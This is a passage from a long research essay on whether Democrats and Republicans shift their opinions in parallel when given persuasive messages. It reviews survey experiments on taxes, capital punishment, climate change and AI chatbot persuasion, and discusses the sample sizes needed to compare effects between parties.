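Choosing the margin takes political as well as statistical judgement. If the true difference is zero, researchers need about 55,000 people for an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 0.05, but only about 14,000 to show that it is smaller than 0.1. The wider margin is hard to defend when the average effect is 0.1, because one party could shift almost three times as much as the other and the difference would still count as negligible. Researchers can also define the margin relative to the size of the effect, since, as Koletzko and colleagues note, a difference of 0.5 may be small compared with an effect of 5 but large compared with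 an effect of 0.2.

Researchers should state the margin before they see the results, or they could pick one that fits. If they didn't state one in advance, readers can work out the smallest margin at which the two shifts would count as equal, which Hartman and Hidalgo call the equivalence confidence interval. For the first row of the table, that is about 0.13 in either direction.

### When the answer scale runs out

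A precise estimate can still mislead if one party starts near the end of the scale. Suppose a warning would make everyone one point more worried on a scale from 0 to 10, but 25% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans already choose 10. These people cannot give a higher answer, so the Democratic average rises by 0.75 and the Republican average by 0.95. Republicans seem to have moved further, although underlying worry rose equally in both parties.

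Coppock mentions the rise in President George W. Bush's poll approval after the attacks of 11 September 2001, from 30% to 81% among Democrats and from 88% to 98% among Republicans. Democrats moved 51 points and Republicans 10, but Republicans had only 12 points left to gain. The odds of approving rose by much closer amounts, about tenfold for Democrats and sevenfold for Republicans.

Nobody can observe underlying opinion directly, so it is unclear how serious this problem usually is. *Causal inference for ordinal outcomes* (2015) gives an example in which two underlying effects look the same in people's answers even though one is five times as large as the other. But *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a paper on wellbeing surveys, finds that many people use rating scales linearly or nearly linearly and that extreme departures from linearity are rare.

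The direction of an effect is easier to establish than its size. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) shows that researchers can use survey answers to tell whether an effect is positive or negative if its direction is the same for everyone, but urges caution in comparing the sizes of effects. Scale limits are therefore a greater problem for the claim that both parties move equally than for the claim that neither moves backwards.

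Researchers can reduce the problem with a finer scale. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used sliders from 0 to 100 for this reason in an experiment on satellite security. Researchers can also report how many people in each party chose the highest and lowest answers before the treatment, or in the control group.

### Party as a marker and as a cause

Even a real difference in effects does not show that party loyalty caused it, because the experiment randomly assigns the warning but not party. Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, education, religion, choice of news and other ways. If younger people respond more strongly to warnings about AI, and Democrats are younger on average, party will predict the response even if it doesn't influence it. In Coppock's words, party could be "a marker for the true unobserved causes".

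In *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, Bansak (2017) distinguishes whether an effect differs between groups from whether changing a person's group would change the effect on that person. Researchers often confuse these two questions. A campaigner deciding whom to address may only need to answer the first, but a researcher testing for partisan motivated reasoning has to answer the second.

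Researchers need to include both age and a warning-by-age term in the regression, because age alone only allows for young and old people starting at different levels of worry, not for their responding differently to the warning. Bansak proposes comparing Democrats with similar Republicans, first among people who read the warning and then among those who did not, and subtracting the second gap from the first. This isolates the influence of party only if the researchers have measured every other relevant characteristic, and they may well have missed some, such as distrust of universities.

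Equal shifts are ambiguous for the same reason. Party loyalty might make Republicans less responsive to a warning while the warning's novelty makes them more responsive, and the two effects could cancel out.

Researchers cannot randomly make people Democrats or Republicans, but they can randomise some of the ways in which party might matter:

- They can attribute the same warning to a Republican or a Democratic senator.
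- They can remind half of the participants of their party identity, or tell them where its leaders stand, before everyone reads the same text.
- They can give people a reason to prefer one conclusion, as Little and Nunnari did when they assigned participants a side to argue.

If Republicans resist a warning only after a reminder of their party, age and education cannot explain the resistance, because researchers assigned the reminder at random. Changing the source of the warning gives results that are harder to interpret because, as Tappin and colleagues object, it also changes how credible the warning seems. Assigning participants a motive gets closest to the mechanism. Little and Nunnari describe another approach, in which researchers present the same information either as fact or as a hypothetical, on the theory that people have less reason to resist a hypothetical conclusion.

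These designs need even larger samples. To test whether a reminder changes the difference between the parties' responses, researchers have to compare eight groups, which doubles the standard error again to 8/√N. They would need about 200,000 people to detect a change of 0.05 and about 12,500 to detect a change of 0.2.

Researchers also need to know whether the treatment worked as intended. In the discussion that Coppock and colleagues published, Diana Mutz complained that most survey experiments never check this. She said the right check for persuasive information is whether people believed it.

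### A checklist for experiments that compare the parties

- Do the researchers report the effect in each party, and the difference between the effects with its own standard error or interval?
- Did they ask about party before the treatment, so that the message could not influence who called themselves a Republican? Did they count leaners?
- How small a difference could the experiment detect? With equal parties and no earlier answers to adjust for, the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power is about 11.2/√N standard deviations, or 0.25 for 2,000 people.
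- If they conclude that the parties moved equally, does the interval exclude differences large enough to matter?
- Did they plan the comparison in advance, or is it one of many that they tried?
- Was either party already near the end of the scale?
- Did the message include a party cue or a source that one party trusts more?
- Did they randomise a motive, an identity cue or a source? If they randomised only the message, the experiment can show whether the parties responded differently but not whether party loyalty was the reason.

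## Persuasion experiments on other political issues

The experiment Coppock uses to introduce persuasion in parallel tested the article in favour of a flat tax on members of the general public as well as policy professionals. Among the public, the difference between the parties' responses was statistically significant.

### The flat-tax experiment

The article was a real, roughly 1,000-word piece that Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2015. Paul proposed a flat tax of 14.5%, arguing mainly that it would be fairer. He also called the tax authority a "rogue agency" and promised to close loopholes so that the plan would not be a gift to the rich.

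Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read this article or no article. Everyone then rated a flat tax on incomes above $50,000 from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour), and answered the same question again ten days later. The results below come from 860 workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and 518 policy professionals such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers. Neither sample is representative of Americans. The table gives effects in scale points, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is the Republican effect minus the Democratic one.

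| Sample | When asked | Republicans | Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Immediately | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.59 (0.25) |
| Mechanical Turk | After ten days | 0.91 (0.22) | 0.32 (0.15) | 0.59 (0.27) |
| Professionals | Immediately | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.20) | 0.23 (0.32) |
| Professionals | After ten days | 0.18 (0.25) | 0.13 (0.20) | 0.05 (0.32) |

On Mechanical Turk, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, a difference of 0.59 points. If the two effects were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large only about 2% of the time. Answers in the control group had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the difference is roughly 0.3 standard deviations. That is three times what Coppock considers the typical effect of an entire article. Republicans already liked the flat tax just over one point more than Democrats did,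 and the article widened that gap by around half.

The difference also lasted for ten days, after which 80% of the Republican effect and 58% of the Democratic effect remained, so Republicans had moved almost three times as far as Democrats. Among the professionals, both effects fell to less than half their original size, and neither was still distinguishable from zero. The professionals disagreed more to begin with, by about 2.5 points, but the effects on the two parties differed by less. These estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, but they are not evidence that parties respond less alike when they disagree more.

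### Why Coppock calls the result parallel

Coppock describes these results as clear evidence of persuasion in parallel and calls the differences in effect size "mild". Every effect was in the direction that Paul intended, so there was no backlash.

This reasoning supports the weak form of the hypothesis. The Mechanical Turk results contradict the strong form, that both parties move by about the same amount, because one party moved twice as far as the other.

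One possible defence of parallel persuasion is that the bottom of the seven-point scale hid some of the Democratic movement. Coppock's doctoral dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), discusses the more general problem that comparisons of effects depend on the scale. If support rises from 5% to 10% in one group and from 50% to 55% in another, both gain five percentage points. But on a probit scale, which converts percentages into positions on a bell curve, the first group moves by 0.36 and the second by only 0.13. Coppock points out that a change of scale can usually make unequal effects equal or equal effects unequal, so the same defence can be used just as well against parallel persuasion. He therefore relies on the weak form. The problem mostly disappears when two groups start from the same place, so an experiment on AI could give a clearer answer than one on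 taxes if the parties start closer together on AI.

The article also included a party cue by identifying Paul as a "Republican from Kentucky". Coppock argues that the arguments, rather than the cue, probably caused most of the effect, since Paul was trying to distinguish his plan from those of other Republicans in the presidential primary.

Other participants in the experiment read one of four other libertarian articles, all by scholars at the Cato Institute, the think tank where Ekins and Kirby worked. On Mechanical Turk, Coppock and colleagues found no significant difference between partisan groups for the articles on climate change, veterans' health care and Wall Street. The evidence of a difference was borderline for the article on railway spending (p = 0.045) and strongest for the one on the flat tax (p = 0.009), the only article by a politician. A party cue would produce this pattern,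 but a single article cannot establish the reason. The climate article is the closest of the five to the debate about AI because it disputes alarm about a risk. It moved readers by 0.43 points on average, with no sign that the parties differed (p = 0.85).

The five articles moved Republicans on Mechanical Turk by an average of 0.88 points and Democrats by 0.58. The difference of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.09, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Coppock and colleagues had predicted that Democrats would move less, and concluded that the differences between parties were "not enormous". Since every article argued for a libertarian position, these results don't show whether Republicans are easier to persuade in general or only found these arguments more appealing.

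The articles were also unusually persuasive. According to the *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, the average effect was 0.52 standard deviations on Mechanical Turk and 0.28 among professionals. If the average effect were a more ordinary 0.1 and Republicans moved one and a half times as far as Democrats, researchers would need about 78,000 people to detect the difference. Some experiments may therefore seem to show that both parties respond alike only because the message had little effect on anyone.

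### The other experiments behind the hypothesis

*Persuasion in Parallel* draws on 23 survey experiments. Coppock and collaborators designed some of them, and Coppock repeated or reanalysed other researchers' experiments. The subjects include gun control, the minimum wage, immigration, free trade and drone strikes. One experiment is a redesign of the 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper that made backlash famous. Coppock found no backlash in any of the 23.

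In one experiment, Coppock used Mechanical Turk to repeat a study by Dennis Chong and James Druckman on the Patriot Act, a law that expanded government surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One group read six pieces of information about the law's benefits for national security, and another read six about its threat to civil liberties. The two groups' support for the law then differed by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale. Although the issue was heavily polarised, Coppock found that the effects did not differ by party, sex or education.

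The dissertation compares the parties' responses to many messages, using 20 experiments from 2014 and 2015, all but three of them on Mechanical Turk. The correlation between a message's effect on Democrats and its effect on Republicans was 0.86, so messages that moved one party a lot usually moved the other a lot as well. The parties responded similarly even though they disagreed strongly on the issues. In the control groups, the correlation between their opinions was −0.72, meaning that the policies Democrats liked most were generally the ones Republicans liked least.

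However, effects can be highly correlated across parties even when they differ in size. Suppose liberal messages raise support for a policy by 0.2 among Democrats and 0.1 among Republicans, while conservative messages lower it by 0.1 among Democrats and 0.2 among Republicans. The correlation is then a perfect 1, even though every message moved the sympathetic party twice as far. The correlation of 0.86 is good evidence against backlash, which would make it negative, and is also evidence against the idea that people respond only to messages they agree with. It provides little evidence for or against moderate differences like those in the flat-tax experiment.

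The effects were small and faded with time. The average in the dissertation was 0.21 standard deviations, and Coppock's later estimate for a typical message is about half that. Between 20% and 60% of an effect remained after ten days, depending on the type of message. Effects lasted longer when messages gave people new information than when they only reminded people of familiar considerations. Coppock and colleagues found that about half of the newspaper articles' original effect on Mechanical Turk workers remained after ten days, with little further decline by day 30. The effects faded similarly among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

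People might respond differently to an argument in a heated setting than in a calm survey. Coppock tested this in a global warming experiment by randomly assigning some participants to consider the evidence in a contentious setting. Their views still moved in the direction of the information, but an online survey can probably create only a mild version of a real political quarrel.

### What the hypothesis leaves out

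The hypothesis excludes feelings about the messenger as well as party cues. To separate both from the effect of information, Coppock invents a Thanksgiving dinner at which a conservative uncle argues for a wall on the Mexican border. A progressive relative's support for the wall falls from 2 to 1 on a 100-point scale, support for other border security rises from 20 to 25, and affection for the uncle falls from 90 to 8. Coppock attributes the increased support for border security to the uncle's arguments, and the reduced support for the wall to a group cue, because the relative now associates the wall with bigots.

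Backlash can seem common even when it is rare, because people who are furious with someone may assume that they have rejected everything the person said.

But the example also shows how someone could protect the hypothesis from almost any counterexample. The uncle argued for a wall and the relative came to like it less. This looks like backlash, but Coppock attributes it to a group cue. The weak form is testable only if researchers decide before the experiment whether a message counts as information or as a cue.

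### Campaign advertisements

Advertisements for candidates are a harder test, because viewers know which party each advertisement favours. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements during the 2016 presidential campaign, in 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans. Each week, YouGov showed a new representative sample either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved opinion of the candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Their effect on voting intentions, 0.7 percentage points, was not statistically significant.

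The effect on opinion of the candidate was 0.035 points larger for Democrats than for Republicans, with a standard error of 0.035 and a 90% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.09. Even a difference of 0.09 would be tiny on a five-point scale. But the difference could still be large relative to the average effect, since 0.09 is almost twice that effect.

That comparison also combines advertisements for both sides. When Coppock and colleagues separated them, they found that advertisements favouring the Democrats moved Democratic viewers by 0.106 points, while those favouring the Republicans moved them by −0.026, which is indistinguishable from zero. Partisan motivated reasoning predicts this kind of difference, which was 0.13 with a standard error of about 0.06. Both kinds of advertisement moved Republicans by about the same amount, 0.04 or 0.05. Coppock and colleagues call this partial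 support for the theory that messages work best on people who share the sender's party.

### Factual corrections

Some of the best-known claims of backlash come from experiments on correcting false beliefs. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that corrections could strengthen the belief they were meant to remove. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested many more corrections, some inserted into newspaper articles, and found that readers generally moved towards the facts. For their book *False Alarm* (2020), Porter and Wood randomised more than fifty corrections and, as Coppock reports, found no backlash. Nyhan and Reifler later collaborated with Porter and Wood. In the discussion that Coppock and colleagues published, John Sides said that this joint work and Coppock's book had "really tipped the scales against backlash effects".

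Finding no backlash in fifty corrections strongly supports the weak form, but it doesn't show that Democrats and Republicans moved equally far. Corrections also concern things researchers can check, unlike warnings about AI catastrophe.

A change in belief may not carry over fully to attitudes, either. Coppock describes an experiment by Emily Thorson in which some participants read false negative information about a candidate and some of those then read a correction. The correction improved their opinion of the candidate, but they still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the false claim did.

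### Persuasion by chatbots

Since 2025, researchers have repeated this kind of experiment with AI chatbots, which can answer a person's objections as they come up. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*) is the largest such study. In its three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

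Conversations with the leading models of the time shifted opinion by around 10 points. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted it by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by about 9. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. These are averages over British participants of all views, so they show that people can still be persuaded on political questions, but not whether supporters of opposing parties are persuaded equally.

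Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some models information about the person they were talking to. Depending on the method, this included the person's initial opinion, their reasons for it, and sometimes their party and ideology. Personalisation added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. If Labour and Conservative voters needed very different arguments, personalisation should have helped more. The result therefore fits parallel persuasion, though the models may simply have used the information poorly.

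Two sets of experiments give more direct evidence about Americans. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, recruited 10,417 people through Prolific, an online research platform. In the first study, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35, and more than half of each effect remained five weeks later. The second study also tested arguments about transgender people's use of public toilets and against a $15 minimum wage, the latter a conservative position. Chen and colleagues found similar effects among people who had initially opposed the position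 they heard, but this finding concerns prior opinion, which only partly overlaps with party.

The second set of experiments concerns the 2024 presidential election. Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, randomly assigned more than 2,000 participants to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. These voters had an obvious reason to resist a chatbot that openly supported the other side, so the result is good evidence that partisans don't ignore everything they dislike. It doesn't by itself show that both sides move equally. Likely Harris voters would be the natural comparison, but many already rated Harris so highly that the same chatbot could hardly have moved them as far.

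More recent models are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The result held across issues and positions. Liberal and conservative arguments therefore both worked, but this doesn't show that Democrats and Republicans respond equally to the same argument.

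Chatbot experiments have a basic limitation as tests of parallel persuasion because a chatbot replies to what each person says. A Democrat and a Republican who talk to it about AI risk may hear quite different arguments. If both become five points more worried, they may have done so for different reasons. A fixed text is less persuasive but gives a cleaner comparison because everyone reads the same arguments.

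### Objections from Coppock's critics

The most probing criticism of the hypothesis comes from a 2023 panel on Coppock's book. Coppock hosted the panel but did not join the discussion, so the replies below come mainly from other panellists and from his earlier work.

#### Parallel movement never closes a gap

Diana Mutz asked how Coppock could see any chance of consensus if both sides always move by the same amount. James Druckman agreed that the original gaps would largely remain. Andrew Little thought the problem could be worse outside experiments, because people who see different information may move further apart in their views. Little and Druckman also agreed that shared information might lead people to agree on facts but not on policy.

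Mutz's arithmetic is correct, but two parties can reach a consensus without closing the gap between them. If 50% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans worry about an AI catastrophe, and persuasion adds 15 points to each, majorities of both parties are worried and the gap is still ten points. Something similar happened with same-sex marriage. In polls that Coppock cites, support rose by 28 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans between 2001 and 2019, so the gap grew while the country as a whole became much more favourable.

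#### Unequal movement in the same direction

Sides asked about a message that moves one party two or three times as far as the other, which is almost exactly the flat-tax result. Druckman replied that such a pattern could still be Bayesian, with people evaluating the evidence differently, but was not sure it would count as persuasion in parallel "in the strict sense". Mutz added that some people may already know the information, or that it may concern an aspect of the policy that matters only to some people.

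These are possible causes other than motivated reasoning, but Coppock's experiments cannot show which cause was responsible. The objection therefore remains a problem for the claim that people move by about the same amount, but not for the claim that they move in the same direction.

#### People in experiments have to read the message

Survey respondents read what researchers give them, whereas people normally choose their own news. Sides pointed out that many trends in public opinion are not parallel, and that field experiments, which reach people in their normal surroundings, probably produce smaller effects than survey experiments. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby had already acknowledged that their estimates might be an upper bound, because real readers can skip an article whose title or author they dislike.

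Little saw no contradiction between parallel effects in experiments and diverging trends outside them. Suppose a warning about AI makes anyone who reads it five points more worried, whatever their party, but reaches 40% of Democrats and only 10% of Republicans. Average worry rises by 2 points among Democrats and by 0.5 among Republicans, and a pollster might wrongly conclude that Republicans had resisted the argument. Chen and colleagues also distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, and criticise research on chatbots for studying only acceptance. On this account, the parallel persuasion hypothesis can still describe how people process information, but it is a poor guide to public opinion unless researchers also know who sees which messages.

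#### Real messages carry party cues

Eunji Kim observed that most messages in today's media come with group cues, which led Sides to ask what share of politics can be explained by information. Sides shared Gallup trends showing that the parties had moved together on a few issues, mainly gay rights and marijuana, and apart on many others.

Druckman thought Sides was asking for too much in looking for cases where information matters as much as cues do. For Druckman, it was enough that information matters, and experiments had shown that arguments could still persuade people who had received a contrary cue from their own party's leader. According to Little, cues might also stop having an effect sooner than information does, because people who already know where their party stands may learn nothing from hearing it again but can still learn from a new argument.

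## Experiments that find partisan bias in how people treat evidence

Coppock thinks theories of motivated reasoning confuse disliking a message with not being persuaded by it. An experiment that records only how people rate a message can find bias even if the message changed their views. Many well-known experiments on partisan bias measure how people judge evidence, so they do not directly test whether Democrats' and Republicans' views shift in parallel.

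### The capital punishment experiment

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued that people with strong opinions accept evidence that supports their views at face value and look for faults in the rest. They tested this on 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the students first saw a card with the result, then a longer account of the methods, with criticisms and replies. At both stages they rated how far their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. They used the same scale to rate how well the researchers had done the study.

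The table gives the average ratings. Positive changes are towards supporting capital punishment.

| Rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Change after seeing only the result that found deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Change after seeing only the result that found none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
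| Total change after the full accounts of both studies | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Each side had a higher opinion of the study that agreed with it. By the end, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed, although everyone had read the same material. But in the middle rows, students who had seen only a result card said they had moved towards that result, whichever side they were on. Supporters and opponents reported moving apart only after reading the criticisms, which gave each side reasons to discount the study it disliked.

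### Why people are poor judges of their own change

The final row relies on the students' own reports of how much their opinions had changed. To answer accurately, they had to remember their earlier opinion and compare it with their current one. A firm supporter could easily answer as if the question were "do you support the death penalty?" and report a change of +2 without having changed their opinion.

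Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on capital punishment when they asked people to report their own change. But according to the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), no replication has found it by comparing support measured before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence does make some people more extreme, but not often, and that other apparent cases are people who began neutral and then took a moderate position. Both findings can be true, since a few people may become more extreme without the two sides moving apart on average.

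The experiment also had no control group. All the students read both studies, so nobody can tell what effect either study had on its own, or whether the students would have reported the same changes after simply thinking about the death penalty.

### The same experiment with randomly assigned evidence

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, fixed both problems. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk who clearly supported or opposed capital punishment, and measured their views on seven-point scales in an earlier survey and again at the end. Each participant read two randomly assigned reports. Some read two reports finding that capital punishment reduces crime, some read two finding that it increases crime, and others read inconclusive reports or a mixture.

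One group of 118 people read the same mixture of evidence as the Stanford students. Guess and Coppock analysed this group by the 1979 method and got the same result. Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points better than the other one, and opponents rated it 2.8 points worse. Supporters said they had become 2.6 points more favourable to capital punishment, and opponents said they had become 3.1 points less favourable.

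Comparing the randomly assigned groups, however, shows that both supporters and opponents of capital punishment moved in the direction of the evidence. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* puts the number of participants at 686 and corrects some of the estimates. Replacing two reports against deterrence with two in favour raised support for capital punishment more among supporters (0.68 points) than among opponents (0.23 points), but it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on both sides.

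Unwelcome evidence accounted for almost all of the change in supporters' views on the policy. Each report with evidence against deterrence lowered their support by 0.33 points, while each report with evidence for it raised their support by only 0.01. This is the opposite of what motivated reasoning predicts, but supporters who read mixed evidence already averaged almost 6 out of 7, so they had much more room to move down than up.

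Guess and Coppock asked participants about ideology in this experiment, but not party. The same replacement of reports raised belief in deterrence by about 1.0 points among liberals and 1.2 among conservatives. The comparison is imprecise because there were only 121 conservatives.

Averages can hide individuals who move against the evidence. If many people had done so while others moved towards it, answers would have become more spread out, but Guess and Coppock found no convincing sign of this. Even polarization would not have proved bias. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) shows that people can polarize even when they evaluate evidence without bias.

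The replication shows that biased judgement and persuasion can occur in the same experiment. Participants who read mixed evidence thought better of the study that agreed with them, but the comparison between randomly assigned groups shows that both sides responded to the reports.

### Arguments about issues people care about

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge used political arguments instead of scientific studies. In two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, they found all three of the biases in judging and selecting arguments that their theory is based on.

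Taber and Lodge also reported that participants' views became stronger during the task, especially views that were strong to begin with. But this finding compares participants' later views with their earlier ones, rather than with the views of people who read no arguments. Spending time on gun control could have strengthened their opinions regardless of the arguments' content.

A defender of the theory could reply that later experiments failed to find polarization because they used issues that few participants cared about. For a 2024 study in the *American Political Science Review*, researchers therefore asked participants to describe, in their own words, a political issue that mattered deeply to them. Just under half of the answers were about abortion, health care, guns, immigration or climate change. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, then wrote arguments for and against each participant's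 position. Each participant was randomly assigned to read supporting arguments, opposing arguments or a mixture.

In one of the experiments, participants rated arguments for their position on a core issue 2.7 points stronger than arguments against it, on a seven-point scale. On an issue they cared less about, the gap was about half a point. They also listed their thoughts as they read. On core issues, the share of comments that were dismissive was 12 percentage points higher among people who read opposing arguments than among people who read supporting ones, compared with 5 points on the less important issues. The participants clearly resisted opposing arguments, as Taber and Lodge described.

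Yet their attitudes on the core issues did not become significantly stronger or weaker. On the less important issues, there was some evidence that opposing or mixed arguments weakened attitudes when the researchers had encouraged participants to be accurate. So people who care about an issue may be harder to persuade, which challenges the claim that everyone moves by about the same amount. But there was no sign in this experiment that arguments moved them in the opposite direction.

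Weak arguments probably don't explain this result. When 200 other people compared GPT-3's arguments with ones from a debating website, they preferred GPT-3's opposing arguments half the time. But the arguments were single sentences, and longer or more hostile ones might have different effects. Polarization would also be harder to detect because people tend to hold such strong views on their core issues that they have little room to become more extreme on a seven-point scale.

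### Reading a table of numbers

Dan Kahan and three colleagues studied a more basic skill in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They asked about 1,100 Americans to say what a small table of results showed. In one version, the results came from an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

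The cream did harm, because only 75% of those who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who did not. It can seem to work at first glance because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers labeled as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns in cities reduces crime. Swapping the column headings could make either conclusion correct.

People who were good with numbers were more likely to read the skin cream table correctly. In the handgun version, Democrats did better when the table showed that the ban reduced crime, and Republicans did better when it showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side, compared with about 25 points for less numerate partisans. They concluded that people use their skill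 with numbers selectively, checking the arithmetic more carefully when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

Later studies support the bias itself better than the claim that numerical ability increases it. A Swedish experiment found a similar bias in how people read figures on immigration and crime. But *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) reports that a replication published in 2021 by some of the same researchers found no evidence that numerical ability increases the bias. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the result. Several other recent studies have also questioned the role of numerical ability.

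The test measures whether people interpret data correctly, not whether the data change their minds about gun control. An objection that Tappin and colleagues raised to similar designs could also be made here. Someone who already believes that handgun bans reduce crime has reason to check a table more carefully if it seems to show the opposite, whether or not they care about their party.

### Trusting unwelcome news

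Thaler avoids that objection by telling participants only whether the truth is above or below their own median estimate. Participants placed extra trust in politically welcome messages on subjects including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. This is better evidence of a political motive than the other experiments provide, although the experiment measures trust in a source.

In Thaler's design, a truthful source is always right and an untruthful one is always wrong, so someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that a message comes from a truthful source should also think there is a 60% chance that it is correct. Suppose a participant gives that figure for a welcome message but only 52% for an unwelcome one. Since the participant began at 50%, the welcome message moves their belief 10 points toward what it says, and the unwelcome one moves it 2 points. Backlash, in which belief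 moves away from the message, would require trust to fall below 50%. A real political motive can therefore be consistent with the weak form of the parallel hypothesis, but not with the claim that people move by about the same amount.

Partisan bias may matter less when people have reason to trust the source. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments on 13 voter guides from five American states. A panel of about 20 randomly selected voters wrote each guide, a one-page summary of the facts and the best arguments on both sides, after questioning experts and advocates for several days. In the experiments, 10,872 registered voters answered true-or-false questions about the ballot measures.

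Reading a guide improved people's factual accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations on average. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and Gastil and colleagues found no claim on which the party that was already better informed learned significantly more. These results concern changes in belief, not just ratings. Even with so many voters, the estimate does not rule out a difference between the parties of up to about half the average effect. The guides also reported facts that voters could check, so they are a more favourable case than a forecast about AI.

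### Warnings about climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison with AI risk because it involves expert warnings about a future danger. It also shows what can happen when parties have disagreed about such a danger for years.

The best-known evidence of backlash comes from Sol Hart and Erik Nisbet's *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (2012). They gave 240 adults fictional news stories about how climate change might harm people's health. The victims lived near the participants in some stories and far away in others. The stories widened the gap between the parties in support for policies to reduce climate change, and Republicans became less supportive, a "boomerang effect". Because Hart and Nisbet measured policy attitudes and compared people who had read different things, their result is direct evidence of backlash, unlike the 1979 result.

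However, the experiment was very small. With 240 people, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more between the parties' responses, even if it had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and simply compared readers with non-readers. That is seven times the typical effect of a persuasive message. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations against the message among Republicans would take about 3,100 Republicans. A significant result from such a small experiment probably exaggerates the true effect and could be due to chance.

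Guess and Coppock note that an experiment by Jack Zhou (2016) also found boomerang effects when Republicans read messages about climate change. Backlash on climate may therefore be real, but only a much larger experiment could show that it is common.

A far larger experiment suggests a different pattern. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making the effects of climate change seem closer to people's own lives raised belief in it the most, by 2.3%. Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6%, when people wrote a letter to someone in a future generation. None of the interventions increased the effort participants put into a task that paid for planting trees.

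The effects were largely limited to people who were not already sceptical about climate change, which is a serious problem for the claim that information moves everyone by about the same amount. However, this finding concerns prior belief rather than party, and most participants were not American. Many of the interventions were also exercises, such as writing the letter, rather than arguments, and sceptics may have found them pointless.

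### Party loyalty or prior belief?

If Republicans dismiss an argument for climate change, they may be protecting their party's position, or they may doubt that humans are changing the climate. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, separated these explanations by asking people about both their party and their climate beliefs. The two were only moderately correlated (0.34 in one study and 0.44 in the other), and most Republicans in both studies accepted that humans cause climate change.

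Participants rated their agreement with six arguments from 0 to 100, three supporting the scientific consensus and three opposing it. The arguments mentioned no party or politician. Some participants had unlimited time, and others had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little capacity for careful thought. If people think hard to defend their party, opposing partisans should have disagreed more when they had unlimited time.

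The effect of thinking depended instead on what people already believed. Having time to think raised agreement with arguments against the consensus by about 14 points among Republicans who doubted climate change, but lowered it by about 6 points among Republicans who accepted climate change. Once Bago and colleagues took these beliefs into account, thinking did not significantly increase the influence of party in either study. With 1,007 and 1,266 participants, the studies were too small to rule out a party effect almost half as large as the effect of prior belief.

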